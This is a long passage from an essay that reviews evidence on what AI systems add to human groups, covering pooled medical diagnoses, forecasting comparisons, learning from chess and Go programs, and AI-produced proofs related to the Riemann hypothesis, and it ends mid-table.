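Overall accuracy barely changed, because people became more accurate where the model was right and less accurate where it was wrong, adopting many of its mistakes. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its suggestions was right, people who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in one set of questions and 16% in another. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove the help caused these changes.

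If it did, a new system with the same weaknesses as Sonnet would have less to add to this group than to unaided people, because the group already has most of what the system knows. A system that is right where Sonnet is wrong could add more, because the group would get more of those questions wrong than unaided people would.

### A better test

A good test would measure conditional error correlation, which is how much the system's mistakes overlap with the group's after controlling for question difficulty. The group should have current tools and plenty of time to use them. The questions should include some that the group can't answer, and none should be chosen because models get them wrong.

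One way to account for difficulty is to recruit a second team with the same tools. Suppose team A misses 100 out of 400 questions, and team B gets 20 of those right while the new system gets 35. The system corrects 15 more than team B, and difficulty can't explain the gap because both faced the same questions. With so few questions, the gap has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points, so a smaller one would be hard to distinguish from chance. If the system is also more accurate than team B on the full set, part of the gap reflects accuracy rather than a difference in perspective. Recording which wrong answers each source gives would show whether the system shares the teams' misconceptions.

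The problem that ended Schaeffer and colleagues' pilot would matter less in this test, because people who use language models are the right comparison, provided they work with the models and don't just paste in the output.

The 35 corrections are also an upper limit on what team A could gain, because its members would have to recognise which of the system's answers to accept. Finding out how many they would accept requires a test in which the team and the system work together.

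## Experiments comparing human, AI and mixed groups

People and an AI system can either answer separately and have a formula combine their answers, or the people can see the system's answer before giving their own. Experiments with separate answers have been more encouraging, and the clearest example comes from medicine.

### Pooling separate diagnoses

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, used cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors practise on written descriptions of patients. Doctors had submitted 40,762 answers on 2,133 cases, and each answer listed one or more diseases, starting with the most likely. The researchers gave the same cases to five language models, each of which listed five diseases per case. They then assembled groups by computer, and the members of a group never communicated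 with one another.

A program matched every answer to a standard medical term, so that "HIV disease" and "HIV infection" counted as one diagnosis. A disease then got 1/r points from each list, where r is its place on that list. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight for the source of the list. They based the weight on the source's accuracy on a separate fifth of the cases, with extra credit for being right when others in the group were wrong. The physicians shared a single weight because many had answered too few cases to be weighted individually.

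Suppose that a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and that all the weights are equal.

| Source | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| physician A | pulmonary embolism | pneumonia |
| physician B | heart failure | pulmonary embolism |
| model | pneumonia | pulmonary embolism |

The embolism scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points, pneumonia 1.5 and heart failure 1. The group gets the diagnosis right even though only one of its three members ranked it first.

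Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, and the five models together outperformed 85% of physicians. Adding a model improved the results of single physicians and groups of up to five physicians. Even the weakest model, which did worse than the average physician, generally helped a little. Any extra opinion might help, so Zöller and colleagues also compared groups of equal size. Replacing one physician with either of the two best models made the group more accurate.

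The physicians and models also missed different cases. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and shows the share of all cases in which a model could have supplied a diagnosis the physicians missed.

| | Cases where the correct disease was not on the list | Share of those where a given model listed it | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| one physician | 49% | 31–51% | 15–25% |
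| five physicians pooled | 22% | 17–32% | 4–7% |

Four more doctors, then, could have given a lone doctor most of what a model could offer. A few per cent of cases is still a lot of patients, but a study that compares a model with one doctor will greatly overstate what the model would add to a team.

Physicians also helped models. When a model missed the correct disease, the pooled answers of five physicians included it 55% to 65% of the time. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they named the same wrong disease first less often than two models did. This matters more in diagnosis than on a multiple-choice test, because unrelated mistakes are spread across tens of thousands of possible disorders, while correct answers all name the same one.

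Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in real clinics, since the platform's editors may have left out many of the easy cases that doctors see every day. The study also used old models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro 1.0, Mistral Large and Llama 2 70B), released between March 2023 and March 2024. Adding physicians improved the best of these models least, so physicians may add less to a current one.

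Newer medical comparisons mostly test whether AI outperforms clinicians, not whether pooling their judgments helps. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists recent trials in which leading models matched or outperformed clinicians on selected reasoning tasks, mostly with simulated cases. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, an August 2026 article in the journal *JAMA* says AI alone will probably soon outperform physicians who use AI on five basic cognitive tasks. Neither would rule out a gain from pooling, because a model could be better than every physician and still improve when a formula adds their separate diagnoses to its own. Testing this would require repeating the pooling experiment with 2026 models and with physicians who already use AI.

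### Why advice can fail where pooling works

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like a current language model, but the pattern has continued with newer systems. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks.

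This could happen with the three lists above if both physicians saw the model's list first and adopted its order. Pneumonia would then score 3 points and the embolism 1.5, because the group would have counted the model's mistake three times and lost physician A's correct first choice. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect on questions about AI safety, where people with AI help were less accurate than unaided people when the model was wrong.

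Pooling also spares people the difficult judgement of whether to believe each piece of advice, because a formula can combine the two sources using only their track records.

Advice still helps people who would otherwise have none. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) describes a study of 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecast accuracy by 24% to 28%. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), AI assistance helped people even when researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. The meta-analysis also found that people did better with AI than without it.

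In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose a way to keep judgements separate without, for example, asking five doctors about every patient. One person and an AI each decide independently. If they agree, their decision stands, and if not, a second person breaks the tie. If the first two agree on 80% of cases, the average case needs 1.2 human judgements. Berger and colleagues found that this procedure was more accurate than a majority vote among people, and took less human work, across varied real-world datasets.

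### Scientists and models predicting the same patterns

*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (Li, Zoumpoulis and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on a task closer to research. The researchers recruited 13 professors and 60 doctoral students, and used 25 versions of language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The participants promised not to use AI and spent an average of 2.7 hours on the survey. The models could not search the web or use other tools.

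Everyone had to predict what distinguishes academic papers that mention racial inequality in their title or abstract. They chose from 13 features, such as the paper's field, the share of its authors who are women, and how often the news had recently mentioned inequality. Each participant picked the five features they thought most predictive and said whether each made a mention more or less likely. They also picked three pairs of features they expected to reinforce or weaken each other's effect. They then did the same for gender inequality. The answers came from a machine-learning analysis of roughly 80,000 papers for race and 95,000 for gender.

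For single features, the score is the number of correct features with the right direction, minus the number with the wrong direction, divided by five. Random guessing scores zero on average, and getting two of the five right with none in the wrong direction scores 0.4. The score for pairs works the same way with three picks. Li and colleagues pooled a group's predictions by averaging its members' picks.

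| Task | Average person | Average model | People pooled | Models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| race, single features | 0.411 | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.475 |
| gender, single features | 0.578 | 0.624 | 0.731 | 0.693 |
| race, pairs | 0.128 | 0.400 | 0.348 | 0.528 |
| gender, pairs | −0.005 | −0.013 | −0.009 | −0.017 |

Individually, the models were clearly better than people on two tasks and about level with them on the others, but pooling helped people more. On single features for race, the gain from pooling was 0.173 for people and 0.059 for the models. This turned a tie between individuals into a clear lead for the human crowd, which remained when Li and colleagues compared crowds of equal size. The other differences between the pooled scores could be due to chance.

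People's predictions and errors were on average 86% more diverse than the models', which largely explains their larger gains. But diversity was not enough to make up for people's poor individual predictions on racial pairs, and it did not help on gender pairs, where nearly everyone was guessing. People who had published on inequality did somewhat better on gender pairs, with a pooled score of 0.179, but there were only 17 of them.

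People and models made some of the same mistakes. The share of women among a paper's authors was one of the strongest predictors of whether it mentioned racial inequality, but only 18 of the 98 participants chose it. The share of Asian authors was also among the strongest predictors of whether a paper mentioned gender inequality, but only six participants chose it. Both groups seem to have assumed that authors' race predicts research on race and their gender predicts research on gender, so mixing the two groups would not have corrected the mistake.

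Li and colleagues pooled people only with other people and models only with other models, so their results don't show what a model would add to a group of scientists. They propose testing whether several scientists with one strong model do better than an all-human team, an all-AI team, or one scientist with many models. That hypothesis is sensible because pooling models brought only small gains, so a second model would probably add much less than the first.

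Their scores do show how different the two crowds would have to be. Let a be the human crowd's score, b the models' score, and s the similarity between the two pooled predictions, where 1 means identical. If both predictions have equal influence, the mixture scores:

(a + b) / √(2 + 2s)

On single features for race, this is higher than people's 0.584 if s is below 0.64. For gender, it is higher than people's score if s is below 0.90. On racial pairs, adding the models would improve people's score whatever the similarity, but adding people would improve the models' score only if s were below 0.38. Li and colleagues have released the data, so anyone can calculate s.

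### More varied theories, and better-liked ones

The participants also wrote explanations for their predictions. Li and colleagues turned each explanation into an embedding and looked for clusters. Before anyone saw the correct answers, 92% to 100% of the models' explanations fell into a single cluster on each task, while only 10% to 18% of people's explanations clustered. The average distance between two human explanations was about 2.2 times that between two model explanations. Some of this difference may reflect writing style, since the models wrote more than twice as many words as people and probably wrote more uniformly.

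Two professors then rated samples of the theories without knowing who had written them, and GPT-5.5 rated every theory. The professors and GPT-5.5 preferred the models' theories, which typically had about seven causal paths and five hidden variables, compared with five and two in people's theories. GPT-5.5 tended to give more elaborate theories higher ratings, but they were not reliably more accurate. A research group that chose theories by how convincing they looked would therefore often choose a model's theory, even when a simpler human theory predicted better.

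After seeing the correct answers, both people and models could revise their theories. The models changed theirs 42% more than people did, but by about the same amount whether their predictions had been good or bad. People revised more when their predictions had been more wrong. Seeing the same evidence also reduced the distances between people's theories by about 12%, though they remained far more varied than the models' theories. People seem to have used the evidence more selectively, but it's unclear whether they used it better, because Li and colleagues didn't test whether the revised theories predicted new data.

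### Forecasting against experts

Forecasting tournaments allow a fairer comparison in one respect, because nobody knows the answers in advance and people can use whatever tools they like. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

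In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the comparison depended on a statistical adjustment to account for humans and AI systems answering different questions. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that AI systems had kept improving while the human baseline had not been updated. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is reasonable. The institute had already listed the problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

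From January to May 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a live match that compared the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of a team of leading bots on 99 questions. The bots scored 1.25 points lower than the professionals, with a confidence interval from 4.87 lower to 2.37 higher. In the second quarter of 2025, they had been 20 points behind.

The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. This suggests that each side sometimes had something the other lacked, which is promising for a mixed team, but Metaculus did not pool the two teams. *AI forecasting in 2026* points out that professional forecasters use language models too, which makes them one of the few human groups in these studies that resemble humans with tools.

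There may also be little left for either people or AI to add. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that much of the error comes from chance events nobody can foresee. A tie in 2026 fits their view, but it also fits a trend in which the bots are about to move ahead.

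### Adding models to a market

Prediction markets are a stronger human crowd than people who forecast separately. Traders choose the questions they know about, risk money, and respond to one another. They buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a forecast of 30%. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that the average forecast of several language models had about twice the market's Brier score, a measure of forecast error. An earlier study had found that models matched a human crowd, but its members forecast without interacting.

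A less accurate source can still help if its errors are different enough, and studies disagree about whether models pass that test.

- *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes an AI system that was less accurate than heavily traded markets but improved on them when its forecasts were combined with the prices.
- Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined ForecastBench questions on which forecasters received the market price. None of the 527 forecasters convincingly beat that price, after a correction for testing so many.
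- *ForecastGym* (2026) mixed the average forecast of four models with the market price. The market alone scored 0.176, the models 0.219, an equal mix 0.189, and a mix with 20% weight on the models 0.179.

The last set of figures is enough to work out why mixing failed. If w is the models' weight and D is the average squared difference between the models' forecasts and the market price, the mixture's Brier score is:

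w × 0.219 + (1 − w) × 0.176 − w(1 − w) × D

The equal mix implies that D is about 0.034. Giving the models a small weight helps only if D is larger than the gap in accuracy, which is 0.043. So the models did differ from the market, but not by enough to make up for being less accurate. If the models' accuracy had stayed the same but D had been 0.06, giving them a weight of 14% would have improved the forecast slightly.

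By 2026, market prices were no longer purely human forecasts either. Astral Codex Ten reports a start-up founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. If such systems are trading, prices already reflect some AI forecasts, so another model will have less to add. This may partly explain why *ForecastGym* found no gain a year after *AIA Forecaster* found one, though the two also used different systems and questions.

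### Adding people to a model

Mixing the market price into the forecasts of the four models in *ForecastGym* improved their score considerably, from 0.219 to 0.179 (lower is better). Adding a single human expert may not help at all. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) asked people and models to predict the success of new ventures. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes. Combining them with the best human expert's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67. Simple mixing gives a much weaker source too much influence, so the result does not show whether a smaller weight on the expert would have helped.

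*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Abels and Lenaerts in which mixed groups of 2 to 16 members were more accurate than all-human and all-AI groups. As in the diagnosis study, individual models were more accurate than individual people but less varied.

Few experiments have let teams of people work with a model on forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a pilot with 26 teams of three, 14 of which had access to one of four language models. Some people with a model took its answer, some used it to confirm a guess they had already made, and others went back and forth with it. Participants weren't assigned to these approaches, so any difference in accuracy between them might only reflect how good the forecasters already were. Fourteen teams spread over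 four models are also too few to establish the title's claim that a model's benchmark results don't predict how well its team does.

### What a fixed answer form can record

In all these experiments, the organisers tell participants what to answer and in what form, which makes scoring possible but limits what a new participant can contribute. For example, a forecasting bot might find a document that no trader has read, but its forecast would show only a rise in the estimated probability from 30% to 45%. Like the studies of similarity between models, these experiments also don't record participants' aims, because the organisers chose the questions.

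The diagnosis study was the least able to record new concepts. When an answer matched no standard medical term, the program assigned it to the term with the closest meaning. This is a sensible way to handle spelling and synonyms, but if a model or physician had described an unknown disease, the program would have recorded it as a known one.

Li and colleagues' data could contain new concepts, because participants could name hidden variables in their theories. The models named more than twice as many as people did, but a count doesn't show whether any of them was new or useful. A variable such as "topic popularity" is counted even though it adds little to anyone's understanding. Someone could remove the variables that sociologists already use and test whether the rest predict anything. Li and colleagues also suggest follow-up studies in which people and models choose their own variables and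 design their own tests, so that a participant who thinks the 13 features are the wrong ones could propose another.

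## What people have learned from chess and Go programs

A chess or Go program can try any legal move, however unfamiliar to people, and the rules determine who wins. Professional games are also recorded, so researchers can compare how people played before and after strong programs appeared.

### Learning without human games

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, started by imitating human games. Its successor AlphaZero had only the rules. AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Self-play improves both in a repeating cycle:

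1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it searches ahead, using the network to decide which continuations to examine.
2. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training shifts the network towards the moves that the search preferred.
3. Training also shifts the network's estimates towards the actual results of the games.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games.

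The program's first games are almost random, and no person played any of the games it learns from, so its play is evidence that doesn't come from human records.

Google DeepMind (2026) writes that AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat Stockfish, then one of the best specialised chess programs. AlphaZero came up with new strategies even though people had already analysed chess heavily with such programs. This is one of the few cases in which the people compared with the AI already had powerful tools, although the judgement that the strategies were new comes from AlphaZero's own developer.

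Much of what AlphaZero learned about chess was already familiar to humans. Synced (2021) reported that researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain searched its network for human chess concepts with the help of former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. They scored many positions for each concept and checked whether the network's internal numbers tracked the scores. According to The Decoder, the values of the pieces appeared first, followed by a burst of basic opening knowledge and then a long period of refinement. Finding a concept this way shows that the network holds the information, though perhaps not that it uses it. Still, AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so learning without human examples doesn't guarantee an unfamiliar perspective.

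### Finding concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for the part that was unfamiliar. They treated a concept as a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, so that a position further along the direction has more of the concept. To find one, they compared lines of play that AlphaZero chose with lines that it considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v that satisfies

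v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(rejected)

where z is the list of numbers for a position in each line. If the chosen line gives (3, 1) and the rejected one (1, 2), the direction (1, 0) works, because it scores them 3 and 1. Many directions can satisfy such conditions, so the method favours those that rely on few of the numbers.

A direction might be a quirk of the network that nobody could use. Schut and colleagues therefore tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the relevant moves. They trained it on example positions, then tested whether it chose AlphaZero's moves in new positions involving the same concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

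Schut and colleagues tested the remaining concepts for novelty by comparing positions from human games with positions from AlphaZero's games. For each set, they found the main directions in which the network's numbers varied, then tried to rebuild each concept from those directions. They kept the concepts that the AlphaZero directions rebuilt better than the human ones did. Suppose human games vary only along the first two of three directions, while AlphaZero's games vary along all three. A concept that points along (0.6, 0, 0.8) loses its last component when rebuilt from the human directions, leaving a squared error of 0.64. The AlphaZero directions rebuild it with no error.

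Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but the fourth player's gain was equivalent to about one extra correct answer in sixteen. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied something else between the two sets of puzzles. The players may have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the natural-looking move when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero, and the second set may have been slightly easier. A better puzzle score also doesn't show that they would win more games.

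The 2025 journal version's statement of significance, which *Humans learn new chess concepts from AlphaZero* (2025) reproduces, calls the concepts "machine-unique knowledge", a stronger claim than the novelty test supports. The test compares a concept with the games people have played, and people may understand ideas they seldom get to use. It also doesn't show whether grandmasters with Stockfish would have found the same ideas a few years later. The grandmasters' scores are still the most direct evidence so far that people can learn a concept extracted from a machine and use it, so that it is no longer unique to the machine.

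### Better moves in professional Go

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They scored each move by comparing it with the best move found by KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any person. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the score is 100 − (55 − 52) = 97.

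Quality had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when superhuman programs appeared.

To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence never seen in an earlier game. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game with its first new sequence at move 10 had a novelty score of 50. Players began to leave known sequences earlier once the programs appeared. Before then, the quality of novel moves had been 0.61 points lower than that of other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11, so the gap almost closed.

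Players might simply have memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40% of the human moves matched KataGo's top choice. The other 60% improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that nobody had played before, so memorised answers would rarely apply. Quality still rose for moves 21 to 50.
- Players also chose better replies just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's preferred line.
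- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record, dated just before superhuman AI appeared, hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These results make pure memorisation unlikely. Players could still have borrowed moves that KataGo ranked second, or moves from another program. Move quality was also measured with KataGo, which had the same kind of training as the programs the players had begun to learn from. But a player who applies a borrowed principle in an unfamiliar position has learned something more useful than a single move. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), concluded that observing a program's reasoning does seem to help people. AlphaGo was never available to players, so for most of 2016 they could study its games but not use it to analyse their own.

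The main weakness is again the comparison. No group of professionals carried on without the programs, so the study has to compare the same profession before and after they arrived. The jump followed 66 years with little change, which makes it hard to believe that it would have happened anyway. But professionals mostly had no strong software in those years, so the study measures what superhuman programs added to people who had almost no useful tools.

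*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports a 2025 experiment that compared populations that began with machine players to populations that did not. Each population passed strategies down through successive generations. In the fourth generation, after the machines had gone, people in the first group still played more like the machines than people in the second did. In one case, however, a person discovered the best strategy independently, and later players followed it. So when a machine finds a strategy first, people might still have found it themselves, given enough attempts.

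### New moves that everyone plays

A move that no one played in the past can still be one that everyone plays this year. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined the first eight alternating moves in a corner, where players rely on patterns that the Go community has refined over centuries. It compared professional games from 2003 to 2021 before and after February 2017, when Leela became the first publicly available program of the new kind.

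The old favourites quickly fell out of use. The most popular new pattern went from almost 0% of games to 18.7%. The combined share of the four most common patterns, which had been 8% to 13% for some fifteen years, rose to 37%. Choi and colleagues also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen corners have the same pattern, by adding up the squares of all the patterns' shares. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

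The strongest players converged most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that because the programs don't explain their choices, it takes great skill to work out why a pattern is good and how to follow it up. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that some newer models can justify their moves in English. If those explanations are accurate, they might help weaker players benefit too.

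Professionals now spend less time on the corners and more on later stages, where games diverge and players cannot prepare. So the loss of variety in the corners is consistent with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because players share more of their first moves but combine them in new ways across the board.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond openings. It measures "strategic tension", or how strongly the fate of one group of stones depends on others around the board, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension peaked in 2016–2019, then settled above its old level and closer to that of strong programs. General improvement can't easily explain this increase, because games between stronger human players usually have less tension than games between weaker players.

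The rise began around 2008, though, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that early programs such as Crazy Stone were appearing at about that time, but those programs were much weaker than professionals, who seem unlikely to have learned much from them. Some of the change may have started among human players. Modern professionals play more like programs but are still less accurate. In games that were still close, they made serious errors on 4.4% of moves, compared with 2.1% for a mixed set of programs.

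Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that by 2026 professionals were training with KataGo every day, and many players and fans found the openings repetitive. It also reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choices more than 37% of the time. This is weak evidence that he copies AI, because about 40% of the moves in the dataset studied by Shin and colleagues matched KataGo's, and most of the years it covers came before AlphaGo. The two figures may count different parts of the game, but good players have always found many of the best moves without help.

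Access to a much stronger program can apparently leave ordinary chess players no better at the game and more alike in the openings they play. Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, followed 52,000 people on Lichess, a website where anyone can have a strong program analyse a finished game for free. People who analysed their losses improved, but they were also more motivated. After adjusting for this, Riedl and Bogert found that the analysis had no average effect on learning. They also compared the variety of openings just before and after 42 updates to the site, 24 of which involved the analysis feature, and concluded that AI feedback reduced variety. The adjustment depends on assumptions about why people use the feature, and amateurs who glance at a list of mistakes may learn less than professionals who study for hours.

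### From newcomer to standard equipment

AlphaGo's victory came eleven months before Leela's release. Within a few years, professionals without such a program were at a disadvantage, and the programs had become part of the standard tools that any later system must improve on. A new Go program that beat KataGo in 60% of games might add little for a player who can't yet understand KataGo. Michelle Kim's feature for *MIT Technology Review*, which towforce (2026) quotes in a chess forum, reports that even top players don't understand all of AI's moves, and one said that it "seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension". Better explanations could help these players more than a stronger program would.

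Games also make learning from a machine unusually easy. A program can easily play millions of games, each with an undisputed result, and players who doubt a strange move can test it against a program. Both main studies depended on this clear feedback. Schut and colleagues could mark grandmasters' answers because AlphaZero was known to play better than any person, and Shin and colleagues could grade 71 years of decisions because KataGo could estimate how each move changed the chance of winning. Biologists have no equivalent program for grading past experiments. Choi and colleagues caution that work in fields such as healthcare and finance requires broader and less structured skills than Go.

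Chess and Go can show a machine contributing beliefs and concepts, but not aims or evidence about nature. The goal of each game is fixed, so AlphaZero had no opportunity to suggest that chess players should pursue anything except winning. Even within the game, people may care about things that KataGo's estimate of who will win doesn't measure. Lee Sedol, whom Kim interviewed, said that he had learned Go as an art, and that copying moves "from an answer key" is no longer art.

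## AI discoveries in mathematics and science, and whether people would have made them

Researchers can compare thousands of Go games, but a theorem is first proved only once, and nobody can rerun history without the AI system to see how much longer people would have taken. Discoveries in mathematics and science therefore have to be assessed case by case. It helps to ask whether each one needed a concept that people lacked, and whether people with the tools of the day would have made it anyway.

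### Old ideas in a new combination

There are 37,607,912,018 prime numbers below a trillion. A standard formula for estimating such counts is off by only 38,263, well under a million, the square root of a trillion. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that the formula's error never grows much faster than the square root of the number one counts up to.

Mathematicians usually state the Riemann hypothesis in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. Apart from some trivial ones, the points where this function equals zero lie in a strip of the plane between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that they all lie on a single line, at 1/2, as Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Any zero to the right of that line would allow larger errors in the count of primes.

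The *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is only the claim that the zeros keep some fixed distance from the strip's right-hand edge. If none lay beyond 0.9, for example, the error in the count up to x could grow about as fast as x^0.9. As a share of x, the error would shrink tenfold each time x grew ten billion times larger, whereas under the full hypothesis x only has to grow a hundredfold. This guarantee is much weaker, but for many purposes any fixed distance is enough. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) that "the vast majority of consequences" of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one.

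On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 377 results, including an AI-generated proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. The proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected such a proof to require them. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł had pioneered some of the techniques it used.

So the system found a new connection, much as Don Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome. Small language models mostly failed to join facts from different fields when Abreu and colleagues tested them. Dunn and Radziwiłł had helped to invent some of the parts but had not put them together, which suggests that the connection was hard for people to see. They probably had access to AI tools, since by November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some use of AI, according to Quanta Magazine's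 weekly column *Transformation*. But they and other number theorists were able to understand the proof within two weeks.

A smaller result from earlier in 2026 suggests how experts can miss such things. An amateur asked ChatGPT about a problem that had been open for 60 years, and it produced a proof. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao says that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard sequence of moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula well known in related areas, which nobody had thought to apply to this problem. The experts resembled Hong and Page's best agents, which all got stuck in the same places. Experts were still needed, though, because the raw proof was poor and someone had to work out its argument.

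### A proof that nobody had read

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and a more general version of it. He released no paper, only about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Reading the code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than a year and a half.

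The organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own checks, including one with a second, independently written program, all finished without errors. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), such checks establish that the formal statement matches the hypothesis and that the code proves it, but they don't explain the proof. Four days after the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, *After the heroes*, 2026).

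Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Hundreds of papers and books worked out what would follow if it were, and the proof means those results now hold without that condition. Beyond that, mathematicians mostly hoped to gain a method, which they can't use until they understand it.

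It's also too early to say whether the proof contains a new concept. Bartosz Naskręcki's illustrated atlas, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), traces the proof to one difficult estimate of sums over primes. Most of the tools for that estimate come from established number theory, but the proof seems to use them in an unusual way.

An easier version of the problem replaces whole numbers with polynomials. Stepanov's proof of that version relies on multiplicity, the number of times a root repeats. For example, the polynomial (t − 1)³ has the root 1 three times, which you can detect by differentiating it. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. The new proof imitates multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, known operations that each turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over numbers up to a million, the chain has about 1,000 links.

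Mathematicians will probably regard such chains as a new concept if they start using them for other problems. The company Axiom extended the method to related hypotheses within ten days, assuming three published theorems. Alpöge thinks that the right concepts are still missing, and takes any real difficulty as a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment".

### What an unexplained proof is worth

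In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that understanding is part of what makes something a proof. They say a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because any trained reader can in principle check it. That requires a proof that people can follow and pass on to one another. They accept that human proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but say mathematicians can find and repair these because they understand the ideas.

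This is little reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. As Williams points out, the proof could be wrong only if several checking programs all had unnoticed bugs, and few human proofs have been checked so thoroughly. The objection better describes what is missing. De Toffoli and Duede's editors go further in their introduction to the essay, writing that no AI proof has yet given people insight, although the quasi-Riemann proof had done so a month earlier.

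Tao had made a related case in August, before either proof appeared. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, starts with the simple goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps finding that it isn't enough. Solutions also have to be correct. Someone has to explain them clearly, other mathematicians have to absorb and accept them, and eventually the best version should enter the textbooks. In the past, progress at one stage usually brought progress at the others, so mathematicians could reward whoever proved a theorem first. AI can now produce proofs much faster than people can digest them. The two proofs had reached different stages:

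| Stage | Quasi-Riemann, 19 October | Riemann, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| someone finds a proof | yes | yes |
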